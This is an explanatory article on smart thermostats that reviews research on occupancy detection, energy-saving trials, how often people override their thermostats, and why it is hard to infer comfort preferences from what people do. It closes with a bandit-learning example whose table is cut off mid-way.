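People asked 23 times for heat that the system was not providing. Twenty-one of those requests came on scheduled days, and the other two happened because the system wrongly registered someone as absent. The US homes detected people through radio tags on their keys, but one guest had no tag and one resident had left hers in the car. The researchers found 57 errors to correct in the occupancy records. Twelve occurred because people in US 1 forgot their tags, as the house had keyless entry and they did not need their keys. Another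 21 came from people in the UK homes sleeping outside the hours set for sleep, and 18 from a motion sensor that did not cover its whole room.

Only one of the 57 errors changed the miss-time results, because in the other cases the house was warm enough anyway. A false absence does no harm if it ends before the temperature has drifted far. But Scott and colleagues deliberately collected no opinions about comfort, because they tested the system in their own and coworkers' homes and could not be neutral. A temperature near the setpoint does not prove that people are content. The system correctly inferred that one man in Cambridge was at home but heated the house more than he wanted, and he twice turned the heating down because the sun was out.

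In *A novel spatiotemporal home heating controller design* (2018), Kruusimägi, Sharples and Robinson asked people how they felt. They put motion sensors and electric heaters in the rooms of three flats in Nottingham for up to six months, from February to July 2015. Their software estimated how likely each room was to be occupied at each time on each day of the week, and revised the estimates slowly so that one odd day would not change them much.

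Before the trial, the researchers tested a sensor for a day in the kitchen and lounge of a two-person household, whose members wrote down when they came and went. The sensor detected them for only 49.5% of the time they spent there. The researchers suspected that it had missed them while they sat on sofas at the far end of the room. They therefore set the software to treat a room as occupied if the estimated probability was at least 0.4, instead of the 0.8 they would otherwise have used. The lower threshold makes false absences less likely but means heating more empty rooms.

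In the flats, the software reproduced the daily pattern of presence fairly well but overestimated how often people were in each room. The researchers compared its estimates with the sensors' own records. If those sensors also missed half of the time people were present, the true overestimate may have been smaller. The equipment was online only 56–88% of the time, depending on the flat. The study did not measure energy savings.

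The residents rated their comfort through a phone app on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. In the flat where the software aimed for neutral, the average was 3.9. In the two where it aimed for slightly cool, the average was 3.6, although one man cast 301 of the 409 votes. Residents of two flats felt between slightly cool and slightly warm more than 75% of the time. The couple in the third were usually outside that range, partly because they limited the heating to save money, so better occupancy sensing would not have made them comfortable. The households had also overestimated how warm they needed to be, naming temperatures before the trial that were on average 2.1°C above those at which their votes suggested they would feel neutral.

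### Detecting people who sit still

Recent research has concentrated on signals people produce even when still, such as the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, used carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity readings from a student flat in Stockholm. Their three models classified 9–12% of occupied time as empty. This is close to the 10% in the example above, although it applies to readings taken every 30 seconds rather than two-hour windows. The published figures for one model imply that someone was in for about one in six of its "empty" readings.

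The researchers had trained the models on earlier data from the same flat. When they tried the simplest model in another flat, its accuracy fell from 84% to 71%, and it missed about 17% of occupied time. Nearly a third of its "occupied" readings came when that flat was empty. The results from the second flat are probably closer to what customers would experience, since a manufacturer cannot train a model in every home it sells to.

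Radar can detect the tiny chest movements of breathing. Trinh, Creager and Shaker (2026), in *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection*, recorded people lying, sitting and standing almost motionless in a care-facility living room. They adjusted each detection method so that it wrongly reported a person in 1% of the frames from an empty room. At that setting, their baseline method, which mapped distance and direction, detected people in 64% of occupied frames, and their new method detected them in 92%. The radar took ten frames a second, so a thermostat could combine thousands of frames before acting, and a few scattered misses would not matter. But a person hidden behind furniture could still go undetected for hours, and radar in the hallway would not have helped the developer in Arizona if he was working in another room.

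Cameras can count people as well as detect them. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) compared several ways of counting people in indoor surveillance footage. Methods that often missed people caused the controller to apply setbacks while the room was occupied, which saved a moderate amount of energy but made people less comfortable. Refining the results with a large language model reduced these false absences. All of these methods require a camera in the room, and many households would rather be cold occasionally than have one.

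## How often people override the thermostat, and in which direction

A thermostat that correctly detects someone at home still has to choose a temperature. Following a schedule that the household wrote doesn't remove all the guesswork about what people like, because people override even their own schedules. In one large Californian experiment, they did so more than once a day, usually in ways that used more energy.

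### A free thermostat or none

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022, revised 2024), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues tested whether a smart thermostat reduces energy use. Recruiters signed up 1,379 households at malls, markets and festivals in northern and central California between July 2012 and February 2013. All owned their homes and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The researchers offered 689 households, chosen at random, a free, professionally installed Honeywell thermostat, while the other 690 kept their existing thermostats. They compared the two groups' energy use using meter readings that covered the 18 months to December 2013.

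The Honeywell thermostat learned only how the heating and cooling equipment changed the temperature of the house, which it used to time the move from one setpoint to the next. It did not learn what temperatures people liked. They set the schedule themselves and could override it at the wall, on a website or by phone. The experiment therefore can't show whether a device inferred people's wishes correctly. It is useful here because it recorded both the schedule each household chose and the household's overrides.

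Only 73% of the households that received the offer ended up with the thermostat. Another 19% declined it, and installation failed in the remaining 8%. People who accept a new thermostat may differ from those who refuse, so comparing only the accepters with the control group would have undone the randomisation. The researchers instead compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

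effect of having the thermostat = difference between the two groups / share of the offered group that installed it

For example, if the group offered the thermostat had used 0.73% less gas than the control group, the saving in homes with the thermostat would be 1%. The full model also adjusted for the weather, the date and each household's usual consumption.

The thermostat reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Engineering estimates of the kind utilities use to justify rebates had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The 95% range for gas runs from a saving of 2.2% to an increase of 5.6%, which excludes the predicted saving. For electricity, Brandon and colleagues write that their fullest model also rules out the predicted saving, but the standard error they report implies a range of nearly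 4% either way, which includes 1.3%.

### Cool schedules and warm overrides

To find out why the savings had not appeared, the researchers examined nearly four million log entries from 372 of the homes. The logs ran from July 2012 to January 2013. About 95% of the usable data came from northern California, so the researchers focused on the 238 homes there.

Almost all of these households had a schedule, usually from the day of installation, whereas many owners of programmable thermostats had neglected theirs. The schedules averaged 3.7 setpoints a day. The average scheduled temperatures were 63.9°F for heating and 78.9°F for cooling, both more frugal than the 68°F and 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends.

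People overrode their thermostat schedules an average of 1.7 times a day. Heating overrides were most common in the morning and early evening, and cooling overrides increased through the day until about 6 p.m. Some overrides saved energy, but most used more. Heating overrides averaged 67.4°F, 3.5°F above the average scheduled heating setpoint, and cooling overrides averaged 77.5°F, 1.4°F below the average scheduled cooling setpoint. The override and schedule averages cover different hours, so the differences between them do not give the size of a typical change. People had written heating schedules that were colder than they wanted at the time, but their average heating override was still slightly below the government's recommended temperature.

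The design of the thermostat may have contributed to this. As people chose scheduled setpoints, the app compared their choices with those of similar households and rated their efficiency, which may have encouraged them to schedule lower temperatures than they otherwise would have. When someone made a temporary change that saved energy, the system offered to make it permanent. Brandon and colleagues describe no such offer for changes that used more energy. A household could therefore add an energy-saving override to its schedule with one tap instead of repeating it, but one that wanted more warmth had to edit the schedule unprompted or override it again the next day.

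Brandon and colleagues conclude that overrides cancelled the savings from the schedules. This is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because nobody recorded the temperatures in the control homes. As with programmable thermostats, some families may already have been turning the heat down by hand, in which case their new schedules would have saved nothing for the overrides to cancel.

### Why the careful users prove little

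The researchers also looked for households that used the thermostat as engineers had assumed, by ranking the northern Californian homes by how many setpoints they had scheduled. The half with the most setpoints used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less, close to the savings that manufacturers advertise. When the researchers ranked homes by overrides, the households that overrode least showed no significant saving, but the tenth that overrode most used about 32% more gas than the control group.

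Brandon and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone could save 8% by programming the thermostat properly, because households sorted themselves into careful and careless users after they got it. Suppose that half of all households resolve to save gas one winter and cut their use by 16%, while the rest change nothing. The control group contains both kinds, so its average falls by 8%. The thermostat owners who resolved to save also write the most detailed schedules, and their use falls by 16%. Compared with the control group, they seem to have saved about 8% because of the thermostat, even though it had no effect. A fair comparison would use only the control households that would have written detailed schedules, but nobody can identify them.

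The experiment provides some evidence of this kind of sorting. The researchers could not rank 179 of the northern Californian households that had received the offer. These households used about 12% more gas than the control group, and the thermostat can't have caused most of that difference because 143 of them never had it installed. If the households that refused or could not have the thermostat were heavier users for other reasons, the remaining households were probably lighter users for other reasons too.

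A more recent savings claim has the same problem. Resideo's *Honeywell Home Thermostat Users Who Use Scheduling Feature Consistently Can Save* reports average savings of 22% for heating and 17% for cooling among people who consistently used the recommended schedule, based on a December 2024 analysis of more than 6,000 users. Someone who overrides the schedule every evening might not save as much by stopping, because the people who follow it consistently may be the ones it already suits.

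### What counts as an override

Whether 1.7 overrides a day is a lot depends on what researchers count as an override. The Honeywell logs did not label overrides, so Brandon and colleagues inferred them from the time of each change. Scheduled changes normally took effect in the first three seconds of a minute, so they counted changes in that window as scheduled and all others as overrides. If people press buttons at random moments, this method misclassifies about one real override in twenty as scheduled. It also counts a change as an override when someone uses the app to turn the heating down on the way out.

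Most large studies since then have used the records that ecobee customers donate. In these logs a "hold" is any manual change to the current setpoint, including a temporary one. A hold may last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change or indefinitely (Kane and Sharma, 2019, *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*). The duration affects how many holds are recorded. Someone whose holds last two hours may need two in one evening, while someone who chooses an indefinite hold in November may not record another until spring, even though the schedule is out of use all winter. A low override rate can therefore mean either that people are happy with their schedule or that they have abandoned it.

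*Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) used these holds to study overrides between November and March. The table compares its override rate with those from California and the Nest software test described earlier.

| Homes | What the researchers counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Northern California, Honeywell, 2012–13 | Any setpoint change outside the first three seconds of a minute | 1.7 a day |
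| Quebec, ecobee, winter months | A hold, meaning a manual change from the schedule | 0.5 a day |
| Nest customers, six weeks in late summer | A temperature adjustment, which the software could learn from | 0.7–0.8 a day |

The homes, seasons and devices differed between the first two rows, and the Californians had only just received their thermostats, so the threefold gap does not show that Californians are harder to please. The Quebec figure probably describes 119 homes that the researchers had selected from 701. Studies of remote adjustments by utilities use a different measure, the share of adjustments that people override. *A data driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response* reported a share of 12.9%.

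Frequent overrides don't necessarily use much more energy. The average change in the Quebec homes was only about 0.5°C in either direction. Kaspar and colleagues also cite Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner, who analyzed 20,000 ecobee thermostats and found that overrides raised energy use by 2–4% in only a small part of the data.

Overrides are also too rare in most homes to reveal much about the people who live there. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data* used data from more than 100,000 thermostats. A single model for all of them made extremely poor predictions because people behaved so differently, but dividing them into many groups left too little data in each. Researchers often deal with this by dropping homes with few overrides. Kane and Sharma required at least 10 manual changes per home, and a later dissertation, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override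 behavior for demand response applications*, required 25. The resulting models describe people who override fairly often and may predict other people's behavior poorly.

### Should a thermostat trust the schedule or the override?

Households choose both their schedules and their overrides, so each reveals a preference, and the two often conflict. The woman who programmed 68°F in October and chose 72°F in January is one example, and the same conflict appears in hundreds of homes. When a household schedules 64°F and then overrides it to 68°F, a learning thermostat has to give more weight to one of the two settings.

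The case for the schedule is that people plan it and, if they dislike it, can change it once instead of overriding it every day. They may also have a good reason to keep a cool schedule that they often override. If they turn the heat up to 68°F for an evening, the thermostat returns to the schedule at the next setpoint, even if everyone has forgotten about it. If the thermostat learned 68°F from the overrides, the household would have to remember to turn the heat down.

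This argument assumes that somebody thought about the schedule. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026) examined the schedules of 1,263 ecobee thermostats in California from 2017 to 2025. They classified 63.4% of the households as "Passive Default", meaning that those households used only the device's original Home, Sleep and Away schedules, with little difference in temperature between them. The group's typical setpoints did not drift over the nine years, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Many of these households may never have considered their schedules. However, the classification relies partly on schedule names, and people can change the temperatures without changing the names. A group of 40 households kept the same three names but typically set 65°F, 60°F and 58°F, which looks deliberate.

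The case for the override is that the person making it knows how the room feels, as the woman did in January. The weather may also have been different from what she had planned for. *The Impact of Climate Change*, an analysis of smart thermostat records, found that households that let the thermostat choose between heating and cooling responded less to sudden changes in outdoor temperature than households that made the choice themselves, and their heating use stayed higher.

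People override the thermostat only when something prompts them to, so overrides are a poor sample of what they want over the whole day. A man who turns the heat up at 7 a.m. because he has just got out of the shower may be comfortable at the scheduled temperature by 8.

Not every override comes from discomfort. Kaspar and colleagues wanted to model people who turned the heat up because they were cold, so they kept only the homes where lower indoor temperatures went with more setpoint increases, with a correlation stronger than −0.2. Only 119 of the 701 homes qualified. The researchers list habit, saving energy and misunderstanding the thermostat among the other possible reasons for an override. For instance, someone might raise the setpoint in summer to turn off the air conditioning before going out. But the correlation test could also have excluded people who were cold, because rare events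 tend to produce weak correlations even when the cause is real.

Some overrides are part of the household's plan. Brandon and colleagues noticed that a few households scheduled about 55°F in the morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and overrode it at a different time each afternoon or evening. Apparently they knew when they would leave but not when they would be back, so they used the override to turn the heating on when they returned.

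Suppose such a household gets home at 5 p.m. on Monday and Friday, 6 p.m. on Wednesday, 7 p.m. on Tuesday and 9 p.m. on Thursday, and each time sets 68°F until 11 p.m. The household has asked for 23 hours of warmth over the five days. A thermostat that learned to heat the house from 5 p.m. every weekday would provide 30 hours, including seven when nobody was home. The overrides would stop, and anyone who judged the thermostat by its override rate would think it had improved.

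These cases suggest that software should not treat all overrides alike. If people choose the same temperature at the same time every day, their schedule is probably out of date. If they choose the same temperature at varying times, they probably need better occupancy sensing or an easier way to say that they are home. But even a household that makes the same override every day may want the schedule to keep bringing the temperature back down. The Honeywell system could have checked by asking whether to make warmer overrides permanent, as it did for the ones that saved energy. A household that repeatedly refused would have shown that it wanted to keep the cool schedule and still be able to override it.

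### Trials in which the thermostat saved energy

Four British studies of the Nest had more favourable results than the Californian experiment. Nest commissioned them from the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, and worked with the energy supplier Npower. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) estimates from the first three that the thermostat's basic features cut a household's total gas use by 4.5–5%, or its gas use for heating by 6–7%.

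The first study matched 2,248 Nest owners with similar households without one. The third made a similar comparison with later data, using 36 analyses because the meter readings were sparse. Neither study was randomised, since the owners had chosen to get a Nest.

The second study was a randomised trial in about 280 homes in the winter of 2016–17. All already had a programmable timer, a room thermostat and radiator valves, and half received a Nest. The researchers had planned for 400 homes, but many households refused the installation or did not respond when it was due. When a Nest home dropped out, the researchers also removed its paired control home. The remaining Nest households were still slightly wealthier and keener on new technology than the control group. They also had colder weather after the installation, so the estimated saving depends partly on how well the analysis corrected for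 that.

The team also asked participants about their comfort, which Brandon and colleagues did not. Comfort improved in both groups as the weather warmed, and somewhat more in the Nest group. Only 118 Nest households and 78 control households answered the second survey, so this is weak evidence that the Nest made people more comfortable, but it gives some reassurance that, on average, the savings did not come from leaving people cold.

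The fourth study tested Seasonal Savings, an optional feature that lowers the temperature by fractions of a degree at times when people are unlikely to notice, such as overnight. By design, it departed from the learned schedule, and it made no further reductions if anyone touched the thermostat. Nest invited 10,372 Npower customers to use it, and about 85% of those able to accept did. Heating hours fell by 3.8% across all eligible customers, compared with matched Nest owners who were not invited.

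The Bonneville Power Administration and a local utility installed Nest thermostats in 176 homes with heat pumps around Pasco, Washington. Kelsven and Weber (2016), in *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, compared electricity bills before and after the installation, using 40 other homes to account for changes unrelated to the Nest. They estimate an average saving of about 4%.

| Study and energy source | How the researchers chose the comparison | Household energy saved (95% range) |
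|---|---|---|
| California, Honeywell, gas | At random | −1.7% (−5.6% to 2.2%) |
| Britain, first Nest study, gas | By matching | 5.8% (2.6% to 9.0%) |
| Britain, second Nest study, gas, February–April | At random, with many dropouts | 5.6% (1.4% to 9.8%) |
| Britain, second Nest study, gas, February–June | At random, with many dropouts | 4.5% (−1.1% to 10.1%) |
| Britain, third Nest study, gas | By matching | 5.1% (−4.3% to 14.5%) |
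| Washington, Nest, electricity | Before and after, with 40 other homes | 4.0% (1.6% to 6.4%) |

### Why the answers differ

The results disagree less than they appear to, because Brandon and colleagues' range for gas overlaps with the British randomised trial's, especially over the longer period. The true effects could be a small saving in Britain and an even smaller one in California.

If the difference is real, the devices are one likely reason. The Nest set its own schedule, turned the heat down when it detected nobody at home, and displayed a green leaf when people chose frugal settings. With the Honeywell, people had to write the schedule themselves and tap the app when they went out. But no one tested the two in the same homes, so we can't separate the effect of learning from that of occupancy sensing or the green leaf. Climate explains less than one might expect, because the Californian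 control homes used about 1.3 therms of gas a day, or 38 kWh, almost the same as the yearly average of 36 kWh a day in the British trial. The controls that people had before may matter more. Park could describe them in the randomised trial, but Brandon and colleagues had no information about the thermostats that the new ones replaced.

In Washington, some of the saving probably had nothing to do with anyone's preferences. The installers chose a setting called Max Savings, which limits the use of an inefficient backup heater. The Nest also ran the heat pump in fewer, longer cycles. On two days with similar weather, one home's compressor went from 55 short cycles to 8 long ones. Longer cycles may be more efficient, so a thermostat could save energy this way without changing the temperature of the home.

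In the eight homes where Kelsven and Weber had usable sensor data, the average temperature fell by about half a degree Fahrenheit after the Nest was installed, which was not statistically significant. That average combined drops of up to 2.3°F in six homes with rises of 0.6°F and 1.0°F in the other two. The sample is too small to show how common each response was, there were only a few weeks of data from before the installation, and some of the residents worked for the utility or had friends there. One household lowered its nighttime setting from 64°F to 60°F after getting the Nest. Another had varied its daytime setting between 73°F and 76°F and let the house cool to 68–70°F at night. Ten days after the Nest arrived, that household settled into a steady 75°F by day and a warmer 71°F at night.

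## What it means when nobody overrides

People leave their thermostats alone most of the time. *Improving energy efficiency in office buildings through adaptive control* (Gunay, 2016) reports 334 overrides in twenty Ottawa offices over 11,716 occupied hours, or one every 35 hours. Software that learns only from overrides ignores nearly everything it observes, but to learn from the hours without overrides, its designers have to assume something about why nobody pressed a button. The person may have been comfortable, a little cold but busy, or unaware that the buttons worked.

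### Three people who do nothing at 74.5°F

Ann and Bill are hypothetical thermostat users with air conditioning. Ann prefers 74°F and changes the setpoint when the room is more than 1°F from that. Bill prefers 72°F but puts up with anything within 3°F. At 74.5°F, neither touches the thermostat, although Ann is 0.5°F from her preferred temperature and Bill is 2.5°F from his.

An energy-saving thermostat might test a warmer setting, but this won't distinguish Ann from Bill, because both start to object above 75°F. Cooling the room to 71°F will, because Ann turns the temperature up and Bill does nothing. A cooling test uses extra electricity, though, so energy-saving software is unlikely to run one.

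Even testing both warmer and cooler settings is not enough to find the temperature someone prefers. Carol prefers 70°F, but she dislikes being cold, so she acts when the room is more than 1°F too cool yet tolerates it being up to 5°F too warm.

| Room temperature | Ann (prefers 74°F) | Bill (prefers 72°F) | Carol (prefers 70°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.5°F | Turns it up | Turns it up | Turns it up |
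| 71°F | Turns it up | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 74.5°F | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 75.5°F | Turns it down | Turns it down | Turns it down |

Bill and Carol both object only below 69°F or above 75°F, so no test of when they object can tell them apart. If the software assumes that people mind heat and cold equally, it will choose the midpoint, 72°F, which is right for Bill but 2°F too warm for Carol.

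The temperatures people choose when they override would help show what they want, but some people treat the thermostat as a valve. They expect a more extreme setting to heat or cool the room faster, so they set it past the temperature they like. Gunay saw signs of this in the Ottawa offices, where overrides moved the setpoint by 1.5°C on average.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two parts. A reward function *R* scores how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases, laziness and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

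*p*(*R*) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would lead from that reward to that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Every button press Bill makes therefore fits perfectly with the theory that he cares about nothing and simply acts this way, the theory that he gets exactly what he wants at every moment, and the theory that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Watching him for longer would not help, because all three theories would still fit even if the observer knew what he would do in every situation.

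Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between theories that fit the same behaviour, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The three odd theories about Bill are among the shortest because each needs little more than a description of his behaviour, while a realistic account of his tastes and biases takes a longer program. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length in which he wants the reverse. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable to use.

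Nobody seriously believes that Bill wants to be uncomfortable, because we share assumptions about what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. They conclude that a designer has to supply some of these assumptions, since observation alone can't. For a thermostat they can be modest, for example that people press a button when their discomfort outweighs the effort, or that they answer questions about comfort more or less honestly. Learning thermostats can still be useful despite the theorem, but a manufacturer can't use override logs to check whether it has assumed the right things.

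### A trial with few objections

Most households in Ontario pay a time-of-use price for electricity, which varies by fixed periods of the day. In summer 2019, the price was highest from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. That year, ecobee released a feature that cools the house before the price goes up and then lets it get warmer. If a household normally sets its thermostat to 72°F, the feature might raise the setpoint by 1°F to 4°F, depending on a slider that runs from 1 to 5. The slider is set to 4 by default, and choosing 1 turns the feature off.

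Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, tested it in 2,133 homes whose owners had had their thermostats for at least a year. In August 2019 ecobee invited 1,319 of these households, chosen at random, to enrol, and did not invite the other 814. About 80% of the invited households enrolled, but only 367 both entered the electricity details the feature needed and had it switch on. As in the Californian Honeywell experiment, the researchers compared all the invited homes with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference. Peak-time setpoints were on average 0.40°F higher in the invited homes. Since only about a quarter of those homes had the feature running at a typical time, this implies a rise of 1.68°F where it was in use.

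In those homes, the air conditioner's compressor ran for 7.3 fewer minutes in each peak hour, an 88% reduction from the control homes' average of 8.25 minutes. This saved a household C$0.22–0.29 a day.

The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's average setpoint for the same hour and weekday in July, before the trial. They counted a gap only in hours when a sensor detected motion. Discomfort rose by 0.20–0.25°F during peak hours. All of the increase came from the third of households that were usually at home, where discomfort rose by an average of 0.5–0.6°F between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The other two-thirds had no significant increase, partly because the measure counts an empty house as zero discomfort however hot it gets.

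Households overrode their thermostats during peak hours on about 5% of summer weekdays, and on just over 6% when it was hotter than 80°F outside. Households that overrode cancelled the feature's whole adjustment. The slider's average setting stayed just below the default of 4 until the records ended in January 2020, and 72% of households finished with the value they had started with. Another 7% turned the feature off after enrolling.

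### Acceptance or inertia

Blonz and colleagues argue that these results reflect more than inertia. More than three-quarters of the households overrode their thermostats at some point, so overriding was not too much effort. Overrides also followed a rise in indoor temperature, as expected if people use them to get comfortable. And of the 318 households that moved the slider, 45% moved it towards larger savings, which is hard to explain if people tolerated the feature only because stopping it was too much trouble.

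This is good evidence that the feature made few people very uncomfortable, but weaker evidence that people liked the new temperatures. In the homes that were usually empty, the lack of overrides shows nothing about comfort. In the other homes, the average change was too small to make even Ann, the fussiest of the three invented people, override it. The 5% figure covers all the households in the study, including those without the feature, so it can't show whether the feature led to more overrides. It also leaves out any day when the thermostat was already in hold at 10 a.m., and before the trial these thermostats spent about a third of the daytime in hold.

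The slider is the most ambiguous evidence. Everybody in Ontario started at 4, and we would expect an average close to 4 whether people had considered the setting and approved of it or had just tapped "next". Giving different people different defaults would show which. If those who started at 2 stayed at 2 and those who started at 4 stayed at 4, we would learn little from the setting about what either group wants.

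*Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment that varied the default temperature in university residence halls, found that the default influenced residents' settings in every version tested. The main reasons seemed to be the effort of repeatedly changing the temperature, concern for other people's comfort, and not knowing how the thermostats worked. Some residents kept the default because they did not believe they could change it, so software would have been wrong to take their inaction as approval.

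In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, office workers who had adjusted their thermostats more before the experiment were less influenced by the default. This suggests that a week without overrides is better evidence that someone likes the temperature if they have adjusted the thermostat before. Software could give more weight to the hours when such people don't override it, but it would then learn very slowly about someone who never adjusted the thermostat because the temperature had always suited them.

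Discomfort can grow even as people do less about it. *Nudging and usage of thermal comfort-related systems* (2021) studied 36 people in a controlled room with desk fans. When the room was warm, feedback messages led them to use the fans less and put up with the discomfort, although some wanted more than before to be cooler. To someone who saw only the fan use, the messages would have seemed to make people more comfortable.

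### When the utility changes the temperature

Demand response means cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is strained, and utilities often do it by adjusting customers' thermostats remotely. People overrode 12.9% of these adjustments in the study mentioned earlier, but the rate depends heavily on how long a demand response event lasts. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, Kunind Sharma's 2025 dissertation, cites a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, where about 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% did so during an eight-hour one.

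Sharma suggests that discomfort builds up over time and that people act once it passes a limit. In a simplified version, a man might act when the number of degrees multiplied by the number of hours exceeds 6. If the utility makes his house 2°F too warm, he will leave the thermostat alone during a three-hour event but override it soon after the third hour of an eight-hour event. His preferences are the same in both cases, but the shorter event ends before he passes his limit.

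The evidence for this theory is mixed. On 634 thermostats whose owners overrode them fairly often, it predicted overrides better than two simpler theories by one statistical measure and about equally well by another. One simpler theory was that people act when the temperature leaves a comfort zone, and the other was that they act after a fixed delay.

Sharma also found that people who made larger changes made them sooner. Among ecobee owners who lived alone, half of the 8°F overrides came within about 15 minutes of the previous setpoint change, compared with about 30 minutes for 2°F overrides. Half an hour without an override is therefore some evidence that nobody is extremely uncomfortable. But the analysis included only people who overrode within two hours, so it doesn't show how many others were uncomfortable and did nothing.

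Override rates also leave out what people do before an event. Someone who expects the utility to turn the heating down can warm the house first. This clearly shows that they object to being cold, but it doesn't count as an override.

People sometimes don't override because they can't. On August 30, 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers during what it called an energy emergency. They had joined a voluntary programme in return for bill credits, and had been able to override in earlier events. Comparing that afternoon's override rate with earlier ones would wrongly suggest that customers were more satisfied this time. A log of failed attempts to change the temperature would give a better idea of how many objected.

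### Getting used to the setting

People also adapt to a temperature without touching the thermostat. In the Ottawa offices, the indoor temperature at which people pressed a button rose by about 1°C for every 10°C rise outdoors. Gunay attributes such seasonal changes mainly to clothing, but adds that people may dress for the default temperature. In summer, for instance, they may wear warmer clothes than they would like because they know the office will be cold.

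If an office thermostat defaults to 22°C in July, a woman who works there may keep a cardigan at her desk. She is comfortable with it on and has no reason to override the setting, so the thermostat could learn that 22°C suits her. She might be just as comfortable at 24°C without the cardigan, and the building would use less energy.

The timing of a test therefore matters. If the office warms to 24°C overnight, she may object on the first day because she has dressed for the old temperature, then be content a week later. If it warms slowly, she may adapt without ever objecting, or she may be slightly too hot for a month and never do anything about it. These two slow cases look the same in the log, but somebody could distinguish them by asking her whether she would choose to go back to the old temperature.

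Others correct the temperature in ways that a thermostat can't record. One Ottawa office worker usually turned the setpoint down when the room got warmer than 22°C. One Friday afternoon in February the worker left the setpoint alone, and after they went home the room fell to 12°C, well below the setback of 18°C. Gunay infers that the worker had opened a window to cool down and forgotten to close it.

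### Learning from the quiet hours

Gunay built software that treats an hour without a button press as evidence. For each office it estimates the chance that someone will turn the temperature up within the next hour:

chance of a press = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bT*))

Here *T* is the indoor temperature, and the software learns *a* and *b* from what happens in that office. If *a* is 12 and *b* is −0.8, for example, the chance is about 8% at 18°C and less than 1% at 21°C. A second equation of the same form gives the chance that someone will turn the temperature down.

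Each press raises the estimated chance of another press at the current temperature, and each occupied hour without one lowers it a little. Surprising events change the estimate more than expected ones, so a request for heat at 20°C has more effect than one at 15°C. The software also gives each new observation less weight as it collects more data.

In winter it then chooses the temperature at which the chance of someone asking for more heat in the next hour is 2.5%, or once in 40 occupied hours. With the numbers above, that is 19.6°C. The threshold reflects behavior in the twenty offices, where people pressed a button about that often even between 21°C and 24°C, the range with the fewest presses. As hours pass without a press, the setpoint drifts down in winter or up in summer until somebody presses.

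The summer rule would take both Ann and Bill to about 75°F, which is one degree from Ann's ideal and three from Bill's. The software looks for the most energy-saving temperature people will tolerate, and for a tolerant person that can be far from the temperature they like. This is partly deliberate, because Gunay intended people to be mildly uncomfortable occasionally so that the software could learn from their response. Michael Mozer's experimental house similarly dimmed the lights to see whether anyone minded.

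The software ran for a year in eight private offices at an Ottawa university, seven of them used by professors and one empty. Eight similar offices on the floor above kept the usual setpoint of 22°C all year. In the seven occupied offices, the learned setpoints were 2–3°C below 22°C in winter and 2–3°C above it in summer. When occupied, the test offices averaged 20.6°C in the heating season, compared with 21.5°C upstairs, and 22.8°C in the cooling season, compared with 21.3°C. Their heating panels ran for about 400 hours instead of 1,400, but much of that reduction came from turning the heat down for longer when rooms were empty, and some heat probably leaked in from neighbouring rooms.

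The professors overrode the new settings once every three to twenty-five weeks, and none of them complained to the facilities department. Gunay concludes that they were satisfied overall. But the test offices were occupied for an average of only ten hours a week, so for a typical user three weeks meant about 30 hours at the desk. More importantly, the software adjusted the temperature to keep overrides rare. A low override rate shows that the software met its target, but it isn't independent evidence that the target was a good one.

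A survey could have provided that evidence. Gunay decided against one because each group had only seven people, because people tire of repeated questionnaires, and because they might behave differently if they knew someone was studying them. These are reasonable objections, but without a survey we can't tell whether the professor who pressed a button once in twenty-five weeks was the most comfortable of the seven or the most patient. In the thesis, Gunay calls for research on how overrides relate to comfort.

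### Nudging the setpoint and waiting for a reaction

Newer systems test people's reactions more systematically. One approach treats each possible setpoint like a slot machine in the standard multi-armed bandit problem, where a player has to find the best-paying machine by trying them. The software tries a setpoint, records what happens, and gradually favours the setpoints with the best results, while still occasionally trying the others.

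The outcome then depends on what counts as a payoff. In the invented example below, a setpoint gains one point for each degree below 22°C and loses ten points whenever somebody overrides it. Dana and Evan feel equally cold at 20°C, but Evan dislikes making a fuss.

| Setpoint | Points for saving energy | Dana's chance of overriding | Average payoff with Dana | Evan's chance of overriding | Average payoff with Evan |
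|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 0 | 2% | −0.2 | 1% | −0.1 |
| 21°C | 1 | 3% | 0.7 | 1% | 0.9 |
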